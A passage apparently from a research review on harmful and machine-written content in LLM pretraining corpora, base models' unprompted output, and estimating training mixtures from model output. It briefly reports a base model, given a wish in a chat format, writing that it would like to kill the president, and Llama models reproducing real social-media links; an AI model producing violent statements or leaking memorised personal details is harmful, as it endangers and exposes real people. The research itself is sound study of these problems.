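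The overall figure for FineWeb combines a fall in some kinds of harmful content with a rise in others. For sexual content r is about 0.4, so cleaning worked fairly well, but for self-inflicted harm it is 1.8, so harmful pages were more likely than others to survive. Mendu and colleagues also classified pages by subject and found more shopping pages in Common Crawl, and more news, health, law and social topics in C4 and FineWeb. Removing product listings raises the share of everything that remains, including articles about health and crime, where one would expect to find some of the toxic pages. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts accounted for 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, and a page that recommends starvation can read like any other health article. Some of the increase may also be an error, because the prompt's precision was lowest for this kind of harm.

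The sexual content in Common Crawl was mostly explicit pornography, whereas racy descriptions of people made up a larger share of what remained after filtering in C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute this difference to keyword filters, which catch explicit words but miss suggestive prose. A model trained on the filtered text might therefore write less pornography without writing less harmful text overall.

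### Extremist text in Dolma

Dolma is an open English corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, which the Allen Institute for AI compiled for its first OLMo models. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 of its documents for extremist speech, using three published definitions of it. Four language models screened the sample, GPT-4o mini rechecked whatever they flagged, and Mattheis, who studies extremism, read 30 of the documents flagged at both steps.

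The screening models flagged between 195 and 1,356 documents, depending on the model and the definition. After the recheck, the range shrank to between 150 and 286. Of the 30 documents that Mattheis read, ten contained extremist narratives and six were hate speech. The others included news reports, partisan polemics and political discussions from countries where Mattheis lacked the context to judge. Since about half the confirmed documents that Mattheis read were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that 100 of the 200,000 documents were, or one in 2,000.

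The estimate of one in 2,000 is rough because, with only 30 documents read, the share of flagged documents that really are extremist or hateful could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The estimate also leaves out whatever the first step missed, so Nikolaev and Mattheis call it a lower bound. Dolma has around 5 billion documents apart from code, so one in 2,000 would be about 2.5 million extremist or hateful documents. If the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be about 250,000.

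Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that strict rules against jihadist material may have kept it off the open web. The 16 extremist or hateful documents came from 16 different websites, many of them ordinary sites or message boards with comment sections, so a blocklist of extremist websites would remove little of this text. A blocklist might still be worth having for the worst sources, such as Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. The sample contained five documents from Kiwi Farms, which would scale up to roughly 125,000 in all of Dolma.

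Small, selective corpora aren't necessarily cleaner than large ones. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, to mimic the limited amount of language a child hears. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Trhlik and colleagues found the competition's corpus more toxic and hateful than those used to train larger models such as Google's BERT. The organisers have since released a detoxified version.

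### Searching FineWeb-2 and counting Chinese spam

All these audits cover English, and their figures don't apply to other languages. One alternative to sampling is to make a whole corpus searchable. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. The text came from a filtered version of FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, which the Swiss AI project had prepared for its own language model. They searched it for slurs, curses and other abusive terms from published lists. Exact-phrase searches found each term in an average of about 7,600 documents in German, 7,600 in French and 5,900 in Italian. The search software, Elasticsearch, stops counting at 10,000 by default, so the true averages may be higher.

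Search can find passages too rare to turn up in a sample, but a hit doesn't show how the words are used. The top results for a crude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In an English corpus of educational pages, a search for the claim that vaccines cause autism returned both anti-vaccine sites and pages explaining that vaccines don't cause autism. To estimate prevalence from the hits, a person or a classifier would have to judge the pages.

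In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a new tokeniser on a sample of each corpus, a method that needs no list of terms. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur side by side, so an advertising slogan that recurs often enough becomes a single long token. A language model then sorted the tokens into normal text and five kinds of "pollution": adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and meaningless fragments.

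Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the Chinese tokens they counted in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, were pollution, nearly all of it adult content. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, the figure was 25%, mostly gambling. It was below 1% in five corpora whose Chinese sources were selected more carefully. They also measured pollution in the Chinese part of Common Crawl each February. It was 35% in 2021, rose to 63% in 2023, fell back to 35% in 2024 and reached 80% in 2026.

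Zhang and colleagues count only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these percentages are not shares of pages or of all the text. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter. As an invented example, suppose that spam makes up 20% of all tokens, and that half of spam tokens have three or more characters, compared with 5% of ordinary tokens. Long spam tokens are then 10% of the total and long ordinary tokens 4%, so spam appears to make up 71% of the text. Their statement that 69% of the 2026 Chinese crawl is adult content is therefore probably a large overestimate. Comparisons between corpora are safer because the same method applies to each, and a range from 0.5% to 83% is too large to be an artefact of counting.

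The spam also changes quickly. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens across the eleven corpora, 96% appeared in only one, so a blocklist built for one corpus would miss most of the pollution in another. Some of the spam reaches commercial models. After GPT-4o's release, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites.

### Machine-written text

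A corpus collected before late 2022 contains very little text written by chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common AI text is in newer crawls, using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. By August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained writing that AI had produced or edited. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

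Machine-written text is unevenly spread. It appeared on 33% of pages in English only and 17% of pages with no English. The rate was 30% for .com sites and about 6% for .edu and .gov sites. Small websites with few links to them had more of it than prominent ones. A corpus that favours well-known sites should therefore contain less machine-written text than the raw crawl, though these figures aren't enough to work out how much less.

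In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. This is less than a third of the 33% above, although both groups used the same detector, Open Pangram. The figures differ partly because Bestvater and colleagues report the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for its errors. The two groups may also have used different cutoffs for AI editing, since the detector gives a score between 0 and 1 rather than a label.

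The correction works like the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Almost nothing on the web before 2022 came from a chatbot, so the share of pages the detector flags in crawls from that period gives its false-alarm rate. The share of AI text it misses is harder to measure. Visokay and colleagues had to estimate it from test collections, and they acknowledge that after 2022 a change in the detector's hit rate would look just like a change in the amount of AI text. They added a second detector for English pages, but it was barely better than chance. The stated margin of less than one percentage point either way is therefore probably too narrow.

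Estimates for recent pages are more consistent. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out. In its methodology, the Pew Research Center compares this with a study by Dolezal and colleagues, who found AI text on 35% of newly published websites.

If a developer trained a base model on the 2026 crawl without removing this text, the mixture argument implies that a noticeable part of the model's unprompted output would read like a chatbot's prose. Some chatbot habits have already become more common on the web. Bestvater and colleagues found about twice as many em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release as in 2023. But neither study counts transcripts of chatbot conversations separately from articles written with a chatbot, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often a base model would write an assistant's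 side of a dialogue.

### From a count to what a model sees

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, shows how much an audit's result can depend on what is counted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a safety classifier rated 4.7% of documents as harmful in a part of the corpus with about 1.15 trillion tokens. That is almost a hundred times the rate of extremist text in the original Dolma, but both the corpora and the definitions differ. A check of the flagged documents also showed that the classifier's precision was low, and nobody checked how many harmful documents it had missed.

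That 4.7% counts each document once. Dolma 3 repeats documents its makers consider high-quality between two and seven times, and a model trains on every copy. With copies included, harmful documents account for 27.6 billion of 1.15 trillion tokens, or 2.4%. They must be shorter than average, repeated less often, or both. For predicting what a model writes from the start token, the relevant figure would instead be the harmful share of documents, counting every copy.

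Even with an exact count of the toxic documents in a model's training data, we could not work out from that count alone how often the model writes toxic text. After Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on only toxic documents, most of its short samples were still harmless, presumably in part because it had already learned from millions of other pages.

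## What released models write without being asked

Sampling from a released base model is the most direct way to find out what it writes unprompted. The samples show how often harmful or off-topic text appears, but finding the cause is harder because released models differ in much more than their training data.

### Toxic text from the start token

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues drew 10,000 short samples from each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and two versions of CTRL. For every model, the highest toxicity score among 100 samples averaged above 0.5. For most, the highest score among 1,000 samples was above 0.9. The models are now out of date, but the differences between them are still informative.

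GPT-1 needed the fewest samples to reach a high toxicity score, and 9.1% of the sentences in its corpus of novels and other books scored as toxic. GPT-3's unprompted toxicity was about the same as that of the GPT-2 model in the test, although GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Gehman and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI designed GPT-3's corpus to resemble GPT-2's.

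About 1.6% of GPT-2's single samples were toxic, as calculated earlier. A version of GPT-2 almost three times as large had a 0.45 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples, which implies a rate of about 2.4%. If both figures rest on 10,000 samples, the difference is too large to put down to chance. Gehman and colleagues call the effect of size minor, but that description fits their prompted results, which were nearly identical for the two models, better than these unprompted ones.

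The two versions of CTRL are one model started with different tokens. Every training document began with a token that named its source, so a user can ask for a particular kind of text by starting with the right token. Gehman and colleagues used the tokens for Wikipedia and for web pages linked from Reddit. With no other prompt, the Wikipedia version was clearly less toxic than all the other models. The mixture argument predicts this, since the token picks out one component of the corpus, and encyclopedia articles contain little abuse.

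The advantage nearly vanished when the model had to continue half a sentence from the web. After non-toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 was 0.44 for the Wikipedia version and 0.50 for the Reddit-links version. After toxic prompts, it was 0.82 and 0.85. CTRL had learned from web pages and books as well as Wikipedia. The first half of a sentence from a web page is evidence that the text is not from Wikipedia, so by Bayes' rule it should partly cancel the effect of the token. Gehman and colleagues found the result surprising because they thought of the Wikipedia version as a model that had seen only Wikipedia.

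For 1,225 of the 100,000 prompts, all five models produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". If people often complete a phrase with an obscenity, an accurate model will too, so whether that counts as drift is debatable.

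### Gopher and its training data

In 2021, DeepMind tested six models trained on the same corpus, MassiveText, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The largest is Gopher. DeepMind drew 25,000 unprompted samples of up to 100 tokens from each model, using nucleus sampling at 0.9, and scored them with Perspective API. DeepMind also tested GPT-2 and one of its own models trained on C4. The last column of the table shows the reported probabilities converted into rates for single samples.

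| Model | Corpus | Probability of a toxic text in 25 samples | Implied rate per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | MassiveText | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| 417 million | MassiveText | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| 1.4 billion | MassiveText | 0.19 | 0.8% |
| 7.1 billion | MassiveText | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | MassiveText | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 1.4 billion | C4 | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | WebText | 0.42 | 2.2% |

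Larger models were slightly less toxic, although the 7.1-billion-parameter model was the least toxic in the family. Making the model more than 6,000 times larger lowered the probability of toxic text from 0.20 to 0.15. Changing the corpus from MassiveText to C4 at 1.4 billion parameters lowered it from 0.19 to 0.12. GPT-2, which is about the same size as those two models, was far more toxic than either. DeepMind concluded that the corpus probably matters more than size.

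DeepMind also scored text from the training data for toxicity. About 0.8% of it scored above 0.5, compared with 0.6% of samples from the smallest model and 0.4% from Gopher. These counts are somewhat lower than the rates implied by the table, so neither set of figures is precise. The average toxicity score was 0.098 for the training data and 0.075 for Gopher. The models therefore wrote toxic text between half and three-quarters as often as it occurred in their training data, and didn't amplify its toxicity.

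That is fairly close to what the mixture argument predicts. Nucleus sampling may explain some of the shortfall, since it removes unlikely words, including many insults. The figure for the training data may also be too high. Books and computer code had the highest scores in the corpus, and DeepMind suspects that the scores for code reflect the classifier's uncertainty about it. The comparison also assumes that the training passages were about as long as the samples.

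Model size had a clearer effect when the models had prompts to continue. After toxic prompts, larger models wrote more toxic continuations, presumably because they are better at recognising what kind of text they are continuing. This effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. The continuations were still less toxic than the prompts at almost every level of toxicity.

### Fully open models

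When a developer publishes the whole corpus, other researchers can search it for the source of what the model writes. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models. They cut each corpus into pieces of 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each. For each text a model wrote, they retrieved the 100 nearest pieces, compared them with short stretches of the text, and kept the best match for each stretch. They then divided the similarity scores by the median score of human writing from outside the corpora. A score of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the corpus as that human writing is.

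When base models started from an empty string, their text scored as closer in meaning to the training data than when they continued 1,000 tokens of a real document. This is what one would expect if the models were sampling from the training mixture. However, the real documents were Reddit posts and scientific papers from another corpus, which may have steered the models towards subjects that their training data covered less well.

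The unprompted scores fell as the stretches of text grew from 50 tokens to 500. Davydov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise to some extent, but incoherent text would also match nothing in the corpus. Their method also can't measure whether subjects appear in the right proportions, since a model that wrote only recipes would score highly as long as its corpus contained recipes.

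In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared the variety of text from three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with that of their training data. They gave the models openings of three to five tokens from the training data and had them write the next two to four tokens. They estimated the effective number of different continuations, after allowing for the variety of the openings. OLMo's training data had about 339, compared with 297 for plain sampling, 287 for nucleus sampling and 219 for greedy decoding. With plain sampling, Pythia and GPT-Neo each fell about 8% short of their training data.

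Most of the loss under greedy decoding therefore comes from the decoding method. The gap that remains under plain sampling is harder to explain, because a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would have none. The continuations are too short to show which subjects or kinds of document are missing.

For recent open models, it is also unclear which data mixture the output should match. According to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model was trained in three stages. The first used the main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the second used 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and reasoning, and the third extended the length of text the model can handle. The second stage is less than 2% as large as the first, but it comes late, and Gehman and colleagues greatly changed GPT-2's output with only about 150,000 documents at the end of its training. Unprompted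 samples from the finished Olmo 3 model may therefore contain more mathematics and code than the main corpus would suggest.

### Assistants without their chat formatting

Kwon and Zou collected the largest set of near-unprompted text discussed here, with 16,000 samples from each of sixteen models, or 256,000 in all. They used nucleus sampling at 0.9 and let each sample run to 4,096 tokens. None of the sixteen is a base model. All were trained further, as assistants or for step-by-step reasoning, and leaving off the chat formatting doesn't undo that training.

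*Moir* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, was given only the start token, over 52% of its texts took the format of a chat, with the marker that opens an assistant's turn. Adding one random token after the start token was enough to prevent this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared an assistant with its base model on eight open-topic prompts, with 50 samples per prompt. The assistant's topics were much more concentrated than the base model's in every domain.

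The four model families in Kwon and Zou's data tended to write about different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about programming (27.1% of their output) and mathematics (24.6%). The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's output and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Meta's Llama models wrote more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek wrote about religion most often (4.6%), and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the topics, including those of its own output, but programming and mathematics still made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output when either of two other models did the labelling.

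Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect a large amount of exam material in its training data. That is plausible, but the material could have been in the pretraining corpus or in later training data. GPT-OSS suggests that unprompted output can be a poor guide to the pretraining corpus. Less than 0.05% of the text it produced was about religion. OpenAI has not published the corpus, but it would be surprising if a large collection of web text contained so little religion. The output's heavy emphasis on programming and mathematics more likely comes from training the models to reason.

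Repetition also varied by family. Across all the models, 6.8% of samples contained degenerate text, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. The repeated phrases often came from conversations with an assistant. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate samples and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. GPT-OSS also tended to repeat formatting, such as code block markers. A base model would probably repeat other things, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often base models produce degenerate text.

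Some loops contained what looked like personal information. Llama repeated invitations to follow someone on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, with links. Kwon and Zou searched for social-media accounts and email addresses and put the rate at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were dead, but one Llama sample contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. Such invitations are common at the foot of web pages, so the pretraining corpus is a likelier source here than assistant training. The working links suggest that the model had memorised part of a real page. It may have invented the dead ones, or the accounts may have closed since.

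### Continuing passages chosen for risk

Mendu and colleagues ran their HAVOC benchmark on six base models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B. On average, 9.6% of outputs counted as toxic after safe prefixes, and 76.2% after toxic prefixes. The figure was 12.3% for the "passive" class, which combines safe prefixes with topical ones.

The rate at which base models write something toxic after ordinary web text must be much lower than 9.6%. Mendu and colleagues chose the cutting points to maximise risk, so their 9.6% is the rate for innocuous-looking text that comes just before something worse. The benchmark is useful for finding out whether and how models can go wrong after a harmless opening.

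The classifier's mistakes could also account for much of it. If the classifier performed as it did on the 491 test pages (about 5.5% false alarms and 79% detection), the Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce the 9.6% to about 5.6%.

The 76.2% figure has a more specific problem. Mendu and colleagues labelled the prefix together with the continuation, so a toxic prefix followed by harmless text could still count as a toxic output. One of their published examples shows the same weakness with a topical prefix, which reports a claim that microwave ovens cause changes in DNA that can lead to cancer. The Gemma model continued that European women of all ages tend to be reserved about showing their feelings in public. The output counted as toxic, perhaps more because of the microwave claim than because of anything Gemma added.

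The overall rate of 26.8% also depends on the mix of prefixes. The averages imply that about 23% of the prefixes were toxic, and that these produced almost two-thirds of the toxic outputs. With a different mix, the same six models could have had a much higher or lower rate.

Rates were similar across the six models. Mendu and colleagues take this to suggest that better training data could help all of them. The rates may be similar because the developers used similar web text, or because the prefixes were so leading that any competent model would have continued them in much the same way.

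### Base models that refuse

Base models also write refusals, which many researchers had assumed came only from assistant training. In a test with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the base models Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion) refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the assistants built from them. An output counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

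The prompts were laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Like CTRL's source tokens, this layout indicates what kind of document the model is continuing. Assistants in training text often refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is a likely continuation even for a model without safety training.

There is disagreement about where the models learned to refuse. One explanation is that their corpora contained text from ChatGPT and similar systems. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are both newer than ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sounded like a chatbot's. The label "base model" may also be misleading. The developers of Qwen2, the next generation of Qwen, put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into its pretraining corpus, and they may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe text, which could make refusals more common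 by removing examples of people answering harmful requests.

The first LLaMA refused about half the requests even though its corpus predates ChatGPT, which suggests that chatbot text doesn't fully explain the refusals. Pythia, trained on an even older corpus, refused only 13% of requests, but it refused all of them when the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. Models could also have learned to refuse from ordinary people, who write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that" online.

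The older models refused in a different style, however. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, and it often wrote that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Removing one pattern from the internal activity of Qwen and Gemma nearly stopped their refusals, but the same method didn't work on LLaMA. Most likely, a model can learn to refuse from ordinary human writing, and chatbot text or filtering made the newer models refuse like an assistant. The evidence covers only a few models, and no experiment has yet separated the effect of chatbot text from that of filtering.

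Chatbot text in the pretraining data could also be a source of harmful output. In about 30 informal trials, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was given innocuous questions in a chat format and mostly replied as an assistant would. But once, when the user offered to grant it one wish, it wrote that it would like to kill the president. People post transcripts of chatbots misbehaving, and a base model may reproduce that kind of document too. A single output can't establish how often this happens.

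### Data, size, tokenizer and sampling

A difference between released models can have more than one plausible explanation. GPT-1 wrote more toxic text than GPT-2, which is almost the same size. The training data may be one reason, since GPT-1's corpus of books scored as more toxic than GPT-2's corpus. The starting point may be another, since GPT-1 started from a full stop and GPT-2 from a document boundary. In a novel, the sentence after a full stop is often in the middle of a scene, possibly an argument, while a web page usually opens with something like a headline.

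The models also had different tokenizers, so samples with the same number of tokens can differ in length. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another five, a 20-token sample from the second is 25% longer and has more text in which an insult could appear.

Tokenizers can also change which words nucleus sampling removes. Suppose a swear word has a probability of 4% at some point in a text, and more likely words add up to 92%. If the swear word is a single token, nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes it. Now suppose another tokenizer splits it into two pieces, and the first piece also begins a common word with a probability of 30%. The first piece then has a probability of 34%, and sampling keeps it. After it, the common word's ending has a probability of 88% and the swear word's ending 12%. Since 88% is below the 90% threshold, sampling keeps both. So two models that assign the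 same probabilities to the next word can produce toxic text at different rates.

The mixture argument requires toxicity rates from plain sampling, but none of the rates in this section come from it. A sampling cut-off could hide or exaggerate a difference between two corpora, depending on whether toxic words fall just inside or just outside it.

The effect of model size isn't settled either. Unprompted toxicity rose with size in the two GPT-2 models that Gehman and colleagues compared, but fell slightly in DeepMind's family. The models were trained on different corpora, and the samples were 20 tokens long in one study and 100 in the other.

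DeepMind's two 1.4-billion-parameter models come closest to isolating the effect of the data, because DeepMind made both the same size and tested them in the same way. But the comparison uses only one model per corpus, and even two models trained on the same corpus would differ somewhat if they started from different random points.

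## Estimating a training corpus from a model's free output

If a base model's unprompted output has the same make-up as its corpus, researchers should be able to estimate that make-up from the output. This would be useful for the many models whose developers keep their training data secret. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers choose their mixtures, calls this task inverse data mixing and suggests it for future work. Researchers can also use the task to test the mixture argument, by trying it on models with public corpora and checking their estimates against the data.

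### Correlations across base models

Liu and colleagues collected published details of 92 base models. Few of the developers had released a full corpus, so the researchers also used start-token samples to learn about each model's data. GPT-4o-mini sorted the samples into categories by answering a series of questions about each one, such as whether it was coherent, contained code or looked like a web page. On 258 texts from known corpora, it chose the same category as a human annotator 86% of the time.

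The correlation of 0.916 for web text was the highest they found. Books and most features of style did much worse.

| Feature of the text | Correlation between corpus and output |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.92 |
| Reference works | 0.83 |
| Academic writing | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.68 |
| Books | 0.37 |
| Frequency of conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Frequency of question words | 0.55 |
| Frequency of numbers | 0.45 |
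| Frequency of imperative verbs | 0.44 |
| Length in characters | 0.21 |

Liu and colleagues calculated these correlations only for those of the 92 models that were trained on one of three open corpora, the Pile, RefinedWeb or the SmolLM corpus. The reported p-values imply there were 28 such models. Models trained on the same corpus have the same true proportion of web text, so the comparison involves only three distinct corpora. RefinedWeb contains only web pages, while the Pile also has large amounts of code, academic papers and legal text. The correlation for web text could therefore be high largely because models trained on RefinedWeb write more of it than models trained on the Pile.

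The sorting also removed some of the drift. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to label a text incoherent if it mixed several documents. They left incoherent texts out of the shares, so a sample that began as a recipe and ended as an insurance advertisement might not have counted.

### Dataset fingerprints

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tried the harder problem of telling apart corpora that all come from Common Crawl. Their classifier, a language model with 160 million parameters, identified whether a text came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

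Much of the difference between corpora is in the layout. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. Wording seems to matter less. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote every text sentence by sentence, accuracy was still 83.2%, but it dropped to 66.0% when the prompt also said to avoid unnecessary formatting. A classifier that saw only how often each word occurred reached 63.5%.

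They then tested whether these fingerprints carry over into what models write. They used three base models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Each model generated 8,192 texts, each starting from a single token drawn from the first tokens of documents in the model's training corpus. A classifier trained only on the original documents correctly identified the source corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of original documents.

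So the models reproduced whatever distinguishes their corpora, probably including small details of layout. DCLM-Baseline, for example, often has line breaks between sentences because of the software that extracted its text. But the test doesn't check proportions within a corpus, so a model that wrote only biology lessons would still look as if it had trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Mansour and Heckel tested whether the classifier could estimate training proportions from generated text. They used two models trained on SlimPajama, an open corpus with seven sources. One model was trained on all seven, and the other only on books, GitHub code, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text from a single random token, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. For most sources, the resulting proportions were close to the true ones. The classifier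 assigned almost none of the four-source model's texts to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which that model had not been trained on. It did label some Common Crawl text as C4, which is itself filtered from Common Crawl.

### How LLMSurgeon corrects the classifier

Estimating a corpus's make-up by counting a classifier's labels carries the classifier's mistakes into the estimate. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, proposed a correction based on a formula that links a model's data mixture to its loss on each domain. They tested only the raw counts, on 100,000 texts that MAP-NEO 7B generated from just a start token, because nobody has published the formula's constants for large models. Their derivation also treats the average of exp(−loss) as equal to exp(−average loss), which holds only if every text has the same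 loss.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, took a simpler approach and corrected for the classifier's confusions directly. Let πᵢ be the share of a model's output that belongs to domain i. They assume that the text a model writes in a domain resembles the corpus text from that domain, so the output has the distribution

q(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is the distribution of corpus text in domain i. The classifier f gives each text a probability for every domain. Luo and colleagues first run it on reference documents whose domains they know, and record its average answers in a table called a confusion matrix:

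Cᵢⱼ = average of f(x)ⱼ over documents x from domain i

A perfect classifier would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then run the same classifier on N texts from the model and average the results:

p̄ = (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ)

A share πᵢ of these texts comes from domain i, and those texts have the average scores in row i of C. The expected score for domain j is therefore Σᵢ πᵢ Cᵢⱼ, or in matrix form

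p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ

The last step is to find the shares that fit best, by minimising

‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖²

subject to every πᵢ being at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

Suppose the classifier gives web pages an average "book" score of 0.1 and real books an average of 0.7. If books make up 20% of a model's output and web pages the rest, the average book score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. Solving 0.22 = 0.1(1 − π) + 0.7π for the book share π gives the correct 20%. With two domains, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to scores instead of yes-or-no labels. If chance had lowered the average to 0.08, the equation would give about −3%, and the constraint that shares can't be negative would set the book share to zero.

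The calculation becomes unstable when the classifier can barely distinguish two domains. Suppose it gives the right domain an average score of 0.52 and the wrong one 0.48. A change of 0.01 in the observed average then moves the estimate by 25 percentage points. When Luo and colleagues tried to separate C4 from the rest of Common Crawl in the training data of LLaMA-1 7B, their accuracy score fell from 95% to 42%, so they merged the two.

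Even when it works, the correction removes only the classifier's errors. The corrected estimate describes the model's output, so if the model writes a larger share of code than it was trained on, the estimate will overstate the share of code in the corpus. Comparing the estimate with the real corpus therefore tests both the method and how closely the model's output matches its training mixture.

### Comparing the scores with simple guesses

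Luo and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the documented mixture:

1 − ½ Σₖ |aₖ − π̂ₖ|

where aₖ is the true share of domain k and π̂ₖ the estimated one. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have nothing in common. They compared LLMSurgeon mainly with methods adapted from membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular document was in the training data. Many of these scored about 35% for LLaMA-1 7B and 52% for models trained on the Pile. Those are almost exactly the scores for guessing that every domain has an equal share, so they are weak competition.

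For general models, a better guess is that all the training data is web text. Its overlap score equals the web share of the corpus. The table gives overlap scores in percent, with those for the two guesses calculated from the documented mixtures.

| Model | Domains | LLMSurgeon | "All web" | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5 | 81.1 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 6 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 35.1 |
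| LLaMA-1 65B | 6 | 94.3 | 81.6 | 35.1 |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 6 | 89.2 | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| OLMo-3 | 6 | 86.4 | 76.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 | 61.9 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 17 | 63.2 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 17 | 66.0 | 34.1 | 52.3 |

LLMSurgeon scores 10 to 14 points higher than the better guess for most of these models. Its estimates therefore do provide information about the corpus, but much less than a reader might infer from a score of 95%. For OLMo-2, whose corpus is almost entirely web text, the guess scores higher than LLMSurgeon.

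The estimate for StarCoder, a model trained on 87 programming languages, scored only 30.4%. It gave Java and JavaScript no share, although they make up 13% and 10% of the training data, and it put Python at 27% instead of 9%. Several of the membership methods scored about 25.5% here, which is probably what an estimate of equal shares for every language would score.

Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier rather than the matrix calculation. Without that calculation, the scores were 92.8% for OLMo-1B, 93.4% for LLaMA-1 7B and 26.5% for StarCoder.

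High overlap can also hide large errors in small domains. Stack Exchange makes up 2.5% of LLaMA-1's training data, but the estimate for the 7B model was 0.06%. For arXiv papers, the figures were 2.5% and 0.07%. Part of the arXiv error may come from comparing a share of texts with a share of tokens, since papers are long. This can't explain the error for Stack Exchange, whose posts are short. Estimates can also be too high. Among the Pile models, the estimate for a collection of US grant abstracts was about 20 times its true share of 0.35%.

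The choice of prompt matters too. Luo and colleagues compared six styles of prompt and used what they call neutral prompts rather than the start token. Switching to expository prompts lowered the score for OLMo-1B from 94% to 23% but raised Amber's from 79% to 92%. The researchers could tell which style worked because they knew the models' actual training mixes, which someone studying a closed model would not. The fairest test is therefore OLMo-3, for which they fixed every choice in advance. They estimated the web share at 75.4%, close to the true 76.9%, but put Wikipedia's share at 8.3% when it was actually 0.04%.

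### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

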